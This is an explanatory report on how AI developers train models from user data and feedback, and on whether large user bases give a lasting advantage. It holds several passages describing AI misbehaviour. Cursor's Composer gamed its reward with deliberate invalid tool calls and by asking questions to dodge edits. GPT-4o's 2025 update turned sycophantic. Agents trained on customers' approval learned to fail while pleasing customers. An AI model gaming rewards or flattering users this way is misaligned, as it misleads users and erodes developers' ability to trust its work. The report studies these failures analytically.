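Medal is an app for recording and sharing video game clips. Medal says it has more than 15 million players a month, who capture over 2.5 billion clips a year. Its co-founder Pim de Witte now runs General Intuition, which trains models on clips users upload. General Intuition raised $134 million in October 2025 and another $320 million in June 2026, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026).

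General Intuition develops two kinds of model. An action model chooses what to do next, and a world model predicts what will happen as a result. Written as probabilities, they learn

*action model: P(next action, given the frames so far)*

*world model: P(next frame, given the frames so far and the action)*

Both formulas include the player's action, which ordinary video leaves out. When a car in a racing game slides to the left, the player may have steered left, hit a patch of ice, or been rammed by another car. A model trained only on the pictures has to infer the cause. If the clip also records that the player was steering right, the model can learn that the slide was an accident and how a good driver recovers.

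A standard way to train an action model is to penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the player's actual move. If the player steered right and the model gave that move a probability of 20%, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 80% it would be only about 0.2, so training pushes the model towards the player's choice. The action model can then practice in scenes predicted by a world model, where a crash does no damage, before anyone connects it to a robot.

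Accounts differ on what Medal records. The Robot Report describes labels that show exactly which button a player pressed and when. Medal says the labels are "not raw key presses" but descriptions such as "player moved forward". Both accounts could be partly right if software turns the presses into descriptions. The difference matters for privacy and robotics. "Move forward" means roughly the same thing in many games and on a wheeled robot, whereas the W key has no meaning on a robot. But a description may lose the exact timing and strength of a movement, which a machine balancing on two legs would need.

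The company wants models that can perceive, predict and act in both virtual and physical environments. Medal mentions safer driving and navigation, as well as bots that look for faults in games. Small drones would suit such models because pilots already fly many of them with two thumbsticks, the way players control a game character. But unlike a game character, a drone has physical weight, can run out of battery and can be damaged in a crash. Someone also has to translate the model's outputs into commands for the motors.

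De Witte argues that the skills do transfer, and the full title of his interview in Newcomer Pod's *This AI Was Trained on a Billion Video Game Clips* (2026) includes "Now It Controls Robots". But neither a demonstration nor $454 million of investment can show that the gaming data helped, since a model may have learned everything important from later training on the robot itself. Researchers could test this by giving the same robot training to two models, only one of which had first learned from clips, and counting how often each completes a task or hits something.

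Medal's users can opt out, and the company promises to remove their past data if they do. But as with Ever's photos, removing the data would not change any model already trained on it.

Some models trained on video games don't depend on the games' users. MIRA, a model of the car-football game Rocket League, was reportedly trained on matches played by bots, so its performance isn't evidence about the value of Medal's clips. Developers can also use bots to produce as much labelled play as they can afford to run, without anyone's permission. But bots can't easily reproduce the variety of millions of people playing thousands of different games. General Intuition is betting that robots need this variety in their training data to cope with places they have never seen.

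## How is user feedback turned into training, and what does it improve?

Developers can train a chat assistant on users' ratings, edits and replies. For example, if someone asks for a short email, gets a long one and replies "shorter, please", the reply shows what was wrong with the answer. In published experiments, this training has made models better at following instructions and matching people's tastes. There is less evidence that it improves reasoning, and it has sometimes taught models to please users instead of helping them.

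### From a reply to new weights

The developer first logs the request, the answer and what the user did next. Software then converts the user's behaviour into a reward, a number that is higher for better outputs. A thumbs-up might count as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. In a code editor, the reward can depend on whether the programmer keeps the model's edit. In a chat, another model can read the follow-up message and estimate whether the user was satisfied.

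The reward then determines how the weights change. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning,

*change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the output more likely*

A negative reward makes the model less likely to produce that output. Any one rating is unreliable because a user may click thumbs-down on a true answer they didn't like. Developers therefore combine many interactions in each update. They test the new version on a fixed set of tasks, and often on a small group of users, before releasing it to everyone. Conversations with the new version supply the data for the next round.

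Most feedback is implicit. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25% of their messages, but in 26.5% they repeated a request with some feedback, such as a correction or clarification.

Users' edits can give a model a correct answer to copy instead of just a score. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained a model that suggests code as programmers type. After the model makes a suggestion, the software waits until the programmer leaves that part of the file, then saves the code that is now in the suggestion's place. A second model trims this code to the length of one suggestion, and Tencent trains the first model to produce it. The product had more than 10,000 daily users, who sent an average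 of 273 requests each per day, but the main training set contained only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. The engineers spent much of their effort filtering out faulty code, passwords and other unsuitable examples.

### Whose conversations companies use

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, but users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google uses Gemini chats for training when the "Keep Activity" setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The 2025 version of the notice stated that activity saving was on by default for adults.

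In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, changed how it gets users' consent to train on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose by 8 October whether to allow training, and new users choose when they sign up. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years; otherwise, it keeps them for 30 days.

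Giving feedback can override a training opt-out. If a ChatGPT user opts out but later clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google may use the previous 24 hours of chats when someone sends feedback with Keep Activity off. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists rated chats and conversations flagged for safety review among those the company may use. Temporary chats are a more complete way to opt out. OpenAI and Google don't train on them, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes Claude's incognito chats from model improvement.

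More specialized tools can have their own rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on the additional context in a user's coding environment, and the ChatGPT opt-out doesn't change that setting. OpenAI may also use content from personal-account sessions in Daybreak, its programme for more sensitive work, even after a user opts out. It says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

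Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic has the same rule for its commercial products, including Claude Gov, its version for governments. Consumers' chats can still help improve the models that businesses and governments use.

OpenAI and Anthropic expect broad benefits from this data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, and that shared content also helps its models' "general capabilities and safety". Anthropic's 2025 announcement mentions coding, analysis and reasoning as skills that would benefit. Neither document includes measurements to support these claims.

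### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has published an unusually detailed account of its feedback loop, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor's Composer model is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. The company had mostly trained such models in simulated coding environments, but programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, so it began to train on real use as well.

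Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. It converts users' responses into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and updates them. It then runs a set of tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing important has become worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

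The short cycle also improves the training, because nearly all the data comes from the version Cursor is updating. Data from an older version would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares outcomes between users given different versions. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. An A/B test is a good way to show that the new version caused the change, but the improvements in user behaviour were small, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the starting rates.

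Composer also learned two ways to get a better reward without doing better work. One was to deliberately make invalid tool calls, which are badly formed commands to read a file or run a program, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example containing an invalid call, so training discouraged failed edits but not invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

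The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not push Composer back towards editing when it asked too many. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

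Cursor's results show that training on user feedback works at commercial scale. They don't show that casual chats would train a model equally well, because programmers use Cursor for work. Bad code also often fails when programmers run it, which gives them a check that most chat users lack.

### Two ways to learn from conversations

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed reinforcement learning from human interaction, a method for training models on chats. It has two versions. In one, the model reads a user's complaint and rewrites its earlier answer, which pairs a worse original with a better rewrite. In the other, which also works without user feedback, the model writes 64 answers to a request and a separate reward model picks the best and worst. In both, a summary of the user's past preferences, called a persona, helps determine what counts as better.

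The model then learns from these pairs through a technique called direct preference optimization. For the rewrites, the score that training tries to raise is

*score = σ(β × [log(new P(rewrite) ÷ old P(rewrite)) − log(new P(original) ÷ old P(original))])*

P is the probability that the model gives an answer, given the conversation and the persona, and "old" means before this training. β controls how strongly the model responds to the preference, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the score is 0.5. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original. The bracket then equals log 2 − log ½, or log 4, and the score rises to 0.8.

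Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the rewrite altogether. Their method, self-distillation, runs the same model twice over the answer it gave, once with only the conversation so far and once with the user's next message included. The second run shows how likely each word would have been if the model had known what the user was about to say. The training signal is the difference:

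*signal for a word = log P(word, given the conversation and the user's reply) − log P(word, given the conversation alone)*

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose the word "water" had a probability of 60% without the complaint and 6% with it. The signal for that word is the log of the ratio, log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to add it. The word "yes" might go from 50% to 55%, giving a signal of about +0.1, so training slightly reinforces it. Each word gets its own signal, while a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

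This method needs no ratings or separate reward model. It also handles changes of subject. When the next message was an unrelated question, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the signals were close to zero.

### What gets better

Training on user feedback most clearly improves style. Jin and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to compare new answers with ChatGPT's original ones and choose which better suited the user's known preferences. Before training on rewrites, a small version of Meta's Llama won 38.2% of these comparisons. After training, and with the user's persona in the prompt, it won 62.5%. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, and found that after only 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time.

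Models also follow instructions better, though user feedback accounts for only part of the gain. In the same Llama experiment, this time without a persona in the prompt, the win rate for instruction-following rose from 30.6% to 45.5% after training on rewrites based on users' complaints. A comparison model trained on rewrites made without the complaints reached 41.3%. About 11 of the 15 points therefore came from training on the same kinds of requests, and only four from the complaints.

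Gains in instruction-following carry over to standard tests whose questions didn't come from the users. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests.

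The best result for reasoning comes from training on feedback from simulated users. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and had a simulated user point out where each went wrong, without giving the correct step. After the model was trained on rewrites of these solutions, its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of the tests covered subjects outside mathematics, and on a set of graduate-level science questions the score rose from 26.3% to 33.1%. This is the strongest evidence that a skill learned from feedback on one subject can carry over to others. But the simulated user knew where the errors were because people had already marked every step of the solutions, and a student who needs help usually can't point to the mistake.

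Training on real conversations has improved reasoning much less. After self-distillation, Qwen3-8B rose from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding requests, even though its AlpacaEval score rose by eight points.

Coding tools show larger gains, but on the same task that produced the feedback. At Tencent, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The company had trained the model on data from programmers in its own cloud division, but acceptance also rose among outside users, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had evidently learned more than one group's habits. But accepted code isn't necessarily correct, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code programmers leave behind is sometimes a quick compromise. Completing a line of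 code is also much simpler than the agentic work Composer does, and Cursor's published user results cover only its own editor.

None of these experiments tested a model on a high-stakes task before and after training it on consumer chats. The evidence so far suggests that everyday conversations mainly train a model to respond the way people want, which can make it more useful in a hospital or a command centre without adding much to its knowledge.

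### Applying a lesson too widely

A user's comment in one conversation may not apply to others. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) separate feedback into corrections that any good answer would need, preferences that suit only some situations, and comments that contain nothing useful about the answer. For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy about kitchens, and request an unrelated poem in one message. Only the correction should change how the model normally answers.

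In a dataset of real user feedback, Li and colleagues' method classed only about 19% of the comments as corrections, 43% as situational preferences, and 38% as unusable. They therefore trained two small sets of additional weights on top of an unchanged model, one to learn the corrections and the other to learn when to make an optional refinement to an answer and when to leave it alone. With a model of 14 billion weights, this raised the IFEval score by nearly four points and left MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. When the researchers used the same training for both corrections and preferences, the IFEval gain was about two points smaller.

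They also found that simulated feedback was much easier to use than real feedback. In a benchmark with simulated users, 97% of the tasks they examined had feedback that was relevant, specific and practical enough to act on fully, compared with about 50% with real users. Results from simulations, including the gains in mathematical reasoning, may therefore overstate what a company can get from the same number of ordinary chats.

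### When users reward the wrong answer

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to game the reward with real users, because people trying to get something done will notice when it cheats. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. ChatGPT's April 2025 update shows how important that condition is.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April. It was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

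The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone favours the honest answer. If the two scores count equally, the honest answer averages 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer.

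OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test couldn't reveal the sycophancy because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

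The episode also shows how ratings from light conversations can affect serious ones. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a response that praises a poem, the rating helps adjust the same weights the model uses to answer someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

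OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of the ratings. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tests learning from approval under more controlled conditions, though with very small models and simulated users. The models worked as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and each night they trained on the conversations that a judge had marked as successful. In some runs the judge checked whether the agent had completed the task, and in others it was a separate model that read only the customer's reactions.

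The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked an agent that had failed. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and replied that everything was perfect, although the agent had not completed the request. The judge read such reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. When the larger model learned from customers' reactions, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days. The rate rose from 28% to 35% when the true outcome was used in place of the judge.

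This shows that a model rewarded for approval can learn to fail, but not that it learns to manipulate. Kongsilp did not test for deception, and the customers were pleased only because they didn't know what had happened. But a reward for pleasing people would reinforce a misleading answer as strongly as an honest one if users liked both equally. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward evasive or misleading responses, and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

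Being stricter about which reactions count helped only for a while in Kongsilp's simulated online shop, where customers knew the outcome. Kongsilp first used a judge that mistook polite thanks for success, and three of five models almost stopped buying anything after one night of training. A later judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models trained with this judge did nearly as well as those trained on the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen from scores of 53–60 to 9–22 out of 100. Few of their lessons were wrong, but they had only about two a day, and Kongsilp could not establish why they declined.

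Even training on true outcomes can narrow the range of tasks a model does well. About three quarters of the successful customer-service conversations involved airline tasks, which were easier for the models. The larger model trained on true outcomes improved on these tasks, but its success rate on telecom tasks, which it was not trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp ran each condition only three times, and much larger models may retain their skills better.

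Kongsilp recommends learning from users' judgments only where users can check the result. A programmer can run the code, and someone who asked for a shorter email can see its length. But people often ask about a diagnosis or a contract because they can't judge the answer themselves, so in many high-stakes uses their approval is poor evidence that the model was right.

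## How much advantage does a large user base give?

Even where users can judge an answer well, a company with ten times as many users won't necessarily have a much better model. The data flywheel works only if more data makes the product noticeably better and people respond by using it more. Economists have tested both conditions in web search, where companies have learned from users' clicks for decades.

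### A model of the flywheel

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, describe a company's stock of feedback data with one equation:

*dD/dt = ηQ − μD*

D is the amount of useful data the company holds, and dD/dt is how fast that amount is changing. Q is usage, measured in the tokens the model processes for customers. η (eta) is the rate at which the company turns raw usage into good training data. μ (mu) is the rate at which the data loses value as people's requests change. When gains and losses balance, the stock stops changing, at

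*D = ηQ ÷ μ*

Suppose people have a billion conversations a year with a chatbot, 1% of them yield a useful training example, and examples lose value at a rate of 50% a year. The company gains 10 million examples a year, and its stock levels off at the equivalent of 20 million new examples, because a stock of that size loses the equivalent of 10 million a year.

A rival that reached the same usage today would have half that stock in about 17 months. In this model, an early start gives only a temporary lead, and keeping the lead requires more current usage or a higher η. Filtering conversations twice as well has the same effect as doubling the number of users.

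For a large user base to help, more data also has to reduce errors. Suppose data grows in proportion to users, and the error rate is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.1, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Doubling the number of users then cuts errors by about 7%, and ten times the users cuts them by about 21%. A model that got 20% of its answers wrong would still get nearly 16% wrong with ten times the users.

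Small improvements could still decide a market if customers quickly move to the best model. Zhang and Zhang argue that when η ÷ μ is above a threshold, any small lead grows until one company has the whole market, and that below it leads fade. But η and μ don't affect the result of their threshold formula once the stock has settled, because they appear only in ηQ ÷ μD, which then always equals 1. The rest of the formula multiplies how strongly customers respond to quality (1.875 with their baseline numbers) by how much data adds to quality (0.845). The product is about 1.58, well above the 0.6 they give for the force that narrows leads, so the formula predicts a monopoly in the case they describe as stable.

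The model's numbers are calibrated guesses about the industry, so it can't show that AI has a self-reinforcing loop in which one company takes the whole market. It does identify two things to measure: how much quality improves with data, and how many customers that improvement attracts.

### Search engines with less data

In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied what happened when search engines shortened the time they kept users' search logs. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If old logs were valuable, results should have become worse and people should have searched again more often. So Chiou and Tucker measured how often British users went from one search engine straight to another search page, and compared the engine that had changed its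 policy with those that had not.

The study found no significant change after Bing and Yahoo shortened the time they kept users' search records. In the two-month comparison, the share of traffic going on to a typical search site fell by 0.05 percentage points for Bing and 0.01 for Yahoo, from an average of 0.85%. There was also no significant effect when Yahoo lengthened the period again in 2011. But the Yahoo estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a rise of about 0.2 points, or a quarter of the average. The policies also mainly removed information that identified users, such as internet addresses. A search engine could comply and still have a record that most people who typed "tax form" clicked on the same page. The study is therefore better evidence that old personal records add little than that click data adds little.

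*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz used the same algorithm to produce results for 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from its full records down to 0.1% of them. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

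For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and assessors rated them about as highly as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse and still improving when it used all its data, while Google's were only slightly worse than for popular ones. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, although people typed a typical one only about once a week. A small company could therefore match the leader on common requests and still disappoint its users most of the time. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

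A company can learn more from a user's behavior when it already has data about that user. If someone searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a page about cars, the click is more informative when the search engine knows that the person often reads about engines. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that Yahoo's search engine learned faster from many people's searches when it had longer records of the individual people. They warn that studies ignoring this effect may underestimate the advantage of scale. The effect also complicates Chiou and Tucker's result, because the retention policies were meant to limit personal histories.

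### Would Google's data help Bing?

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated how much Bing would gain from the clicks of Google's users. They followed queries that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on a result as the number of searches grew. Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click-through rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 300 searches to 1,900, for example, raised it by about 1.5 percentage points. They compare this with earlier studies, including Schäfer and Sapi's, which found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of 6.1 points over the same range.

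With Google's data, Bing's overall click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google's share of the American desktop market in the study is about eight times Bing's, which is only three doublings. Cliqz was many more doublings behind, so click data could be vital to Cliqz and still add just over one percentage point to Bing's rate. For the same reason, a leading chatbot's user data might give it a large advantage over a company with no users but a small one over its closest competitor.

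Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and extrapolates from new queries to very popular ones. Their evidence on how people respond to quality comes from a field experiment with 2,354 internet users. Some Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for some of them the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results. Those participants noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share of their searches fell by 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points.

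Trying the product mattered much more. Of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to stay with it afterward. When the researchers simply asked other Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. In simulations, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's market share at 88.9%, while making Bing the default in every browser cut it by 39 percentage points.

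The US government's antitrust case against Google provides similar evidence about the second step of the flywheel. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, especially through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine. Allcott and colleagues quote the court's opinion on Google's internal experiments, which suggested that even a significant drop in quality would not significantly reduce its revenue. This means Google could keep its users for reasons other than the quality it gained from their data, though that data may still have helped improve search.

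Klein and colleagues are more favourable to data sharing than Allcott and colleagues, and consider it necessary for more competition in search, though probably not sufficient. The two positions are compatible if a newcomer needs both the data to build a good product and a way to get people to try it.

### From clicks to conversations

These results can't be applied directly to chatbots. Clicks on the results of a search query mostly improve results for that query and similar ones. Feedback on a language model changes weights that the model uses for everything, so a correction in one conversation might improve answers to unrelated questions, just as simulated feedback on mathematics improved answers about science. If so, each piece of feedback would be more valuable than a click.

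A new chatbot, however, depends much less on its users at first than a new search engine does. Cliqz did badly on rare queries because it had almost no clicks to learn from. A language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before, using what it learned from books and websites in pre-training. Its developer needs feedback mainly for what pre-training didn't teach, such as how people want the answer presented.

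Diminishing returns probably also apply in high-stakes settings, as does the value of data about unusual requests. After thousands of requests to shorten an email, more of them add little, while a strange combination of symptoms may come up only once a month. High-stakes work contains many such rare cases, but users often can't judge the answers, so a larger user base may bring more questions without reliable feedback.

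### Character.AI's bet on entertainment

Character.AI was an unusually explicit attempt to use a light product to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed chatbots at Google and left in 2021 because they thought the company was too worried about its brand to release anything fun. In a conversation with the investor Sarah Wang (Shazeer and Wang), Shazeer said the goal was to be both "an AGI company and a product-first company".

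Shazeer favored an AI friend over an AI doctor partly because it was quicker to launch. He also reasoned that companies building for one field are tempted to write special rules that don't work elsewhere. People talk to a friend about everything, so improving the product would require making the model smarter in general and cheap to run for millions of people. Owning both the model and the app would also let the company "pull in lots of user data as feedback".

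The company's investors made a stronger claim. *Investing in Character.AI* (Wang, 2023), written when Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round in March 2023, predicted that companies which fed user engagement back into their models would be among the biggest winners in AI. Wang wrote that Character.AI's flywheel was already "firmly in place", with millions of users spending an average of two hours a day on the platform and the company feeding billions of their interactions back into its model. These figures show that the company had plenty of data, but not that the data improved the model, and Wang had an obvious interest in the company's success.

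The kind of data matters too. Wang praised the model for holding people's attention, and Shazeer called making things up "a feature" of entertainment. Two hours of conversation with an invented pirate may teach a model to play that character entertainingly, but it is much less clear how that would help a hospital.

Character.AI's usage kept growing. People had sent more than 20 billion messages by September 2023, and *Character.AI* (Zender, 2024), a profile of the company, reports six million daily users by July 2024. If a large user base were enough to keep a developer at the frontier, Character.AI should have been in a strong position.

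In August 2024, however, Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence in a deal that valued the company at $2.5 billion. Shazeer and De Freitas went back to Google, and about 30 of the company's 185 employees went with them. Zender said in October 2024 that Character.AI had since begun replacing its own models with open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. By then, the company's former general counsel, Dominic Perella, was running it.

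This is evidence against the strong version of the investors' thesis. If billions of conversations had given Character.AI's model an advantage that others couldn't match, the company would have had little reason to replace it with a model that anyone can download. One likely reason for the switch is that rivals' models were improving quickly without Character.AI's users. Shazeer told Wang in 2023 that the model then in service had cost about $2 million in computing to train the previous year, and that the company could repeat the work for $500,000. Competitors benefited from the same fall in costs. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a company that stops improving loses nearly 30% of the value of its AI each year when the frontier advances by 10%.

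But this case doesn't prove that the conversations were worthless. Character.AI lost its founders and much of its research talent at the same time, and might have kept its own models if they had stayed. It could also fine-tune an open model on its users' chats, which would still help it make better characters even though the chats no longer supported a separate effort to build general AI.

### What Google got

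The clearest thing Google gained from Character.AI was people. Zender reports that Shazeer went to work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The licence, which Zender describes as non-exclusive, may also have given Google access to methods or weights, but that description doesn't show which. The deal alone doesn't show that Google received users' conversations or trained Gemini on them.

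The documented link is therefore the expertise the founders brought back to Google, though much of it came from Google in the first place. Shazeer had worked there for almost 20 years and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. De Freitas had led the development of Google's Meena chatbot. At Character.AI they presumably learned more about serving a model cheaply to millions of people, which would be useful for almost any later product, including high-stakes ones.

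### Data that doesn't need users

A developer can also get training data without a large audience. It can pay doctors or programmers to write good answers and mark the model's mistakes, have one model write examples for another, or set tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

Zhang and Zhang expect synthetic data to strengthen the flywheel, and treat it as something that raises η. But a company with no customers can produce synthetic data if it has enough computing power. It makes more sense to give these sources their own term, S, for the useful data they add each year:

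*D = (ηQ + S) ÷ μ*

If users supply a tenth of the useful data each year and other sources supply the rest, doubling the number of users increases the total by only 10%. With the exponent assumed earlier, errors fall by about 1% instead of 7%. The original estimate of 7% still holds if users supply nearly all the useful data.

The experiments on feedback suggest that many gains don't require an enormous user base. Tencent's code suggestions and the small Qwen model both improved with only tens of thousands of examples, which a modest company could collect. Kongsilp's simulations are also a reason to prefer automatic checks to customers' approval.

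The substitutes for a large user base also have limits. Experts are expensive, synthetic examples can repeat the mistakes of the model that generated them, and nobody can write an automatic check for whether a condolence letter is kind. Real users also ask for things that developers would not have thought to test, and they complain less clearly than simulated users.

For most high-stakes abilities, other sources of training data probably matter more than consumer chats. A developer building a system to find software flaws can test whether each attack works, and one building a diagnostic tool can use confirmed diagnoses. Neither needs to know which of two answers users prefer. A large user base is harder to replace when the system has to understand vague requests from people in a hurry, whether they are students, nurses or soldiers. To measure the difference, a developer could give three copies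 of one model the same amount of further training, one on consumer chats, one on expert-written answers and one on automatically checked tasks, and then test them on the same high-stakes tasks.

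## Does consumer revenue pay for frontier research?

Consumer revenue can pay for research that makes models more useful to hospitals or armies, even if training on consumers' chats does little to help. Spending on video games helped fund the development of hardware now used for AI long before chatbot subscriptions existed.

### Gaming cards

A graphics card draws a game by doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic repeated many times, so the same chips suit it well. In 2007 the graphics card maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its cards for other calculations. Nvidia's gaming cards supported CUDA too, so gamers were paying for a feature that few of them used.

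In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, now known as AlexNet, on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that had launched at about $500 each. The network was too big for one card's memory, so they split it across both. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks.

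Researchers with enough money could train large networks without graphics cards. Also in 2012, a team from Google and Stanford used a thousand machines, with 16,000 processor cores, for three days to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, a team from Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of similar size on just three machines with graphics cards. Neural networks would probably have advanced even if gamers hadn't bought graphics cards, but for some years only in organizations that could afford a thousand machines.

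Gamers no longer pay for most of this hardware. According to Nvidia's annual results, gaming brought in $2.8 billion of its $5.0 billion revenue in the year to January 2016, and data centres brought in $0.3 billion. In the year to January 2025, data centres brought in $115 billion of $130 billion, and gaming $11 billion. Gaming revenue quadrupled between those years, but its share of the total fell from 56% to 9%.

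### OpenAI's account of its growth

OpenAI describes a similar process with ChatGPT. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), the company's chief financial officer writes that "adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". "Compute" means computing power, which OpenAI measures by the electricity its data centres can draw. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute and $2 billion in annualized revenue in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025.

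Revenue therefore stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt, but that doesn't show that revenue paid for the compute. Friar also writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers tracks the compute it has, and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. If so, somebody had to pay for the compute before it brought in revenue from customers.

Annualized revenue also makes a growing company look richer than it is. A company usually calculates it by extending the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI's actual revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, based on audited documents that the Financial Times also verified.

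| OpenAI's accounts, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the service) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
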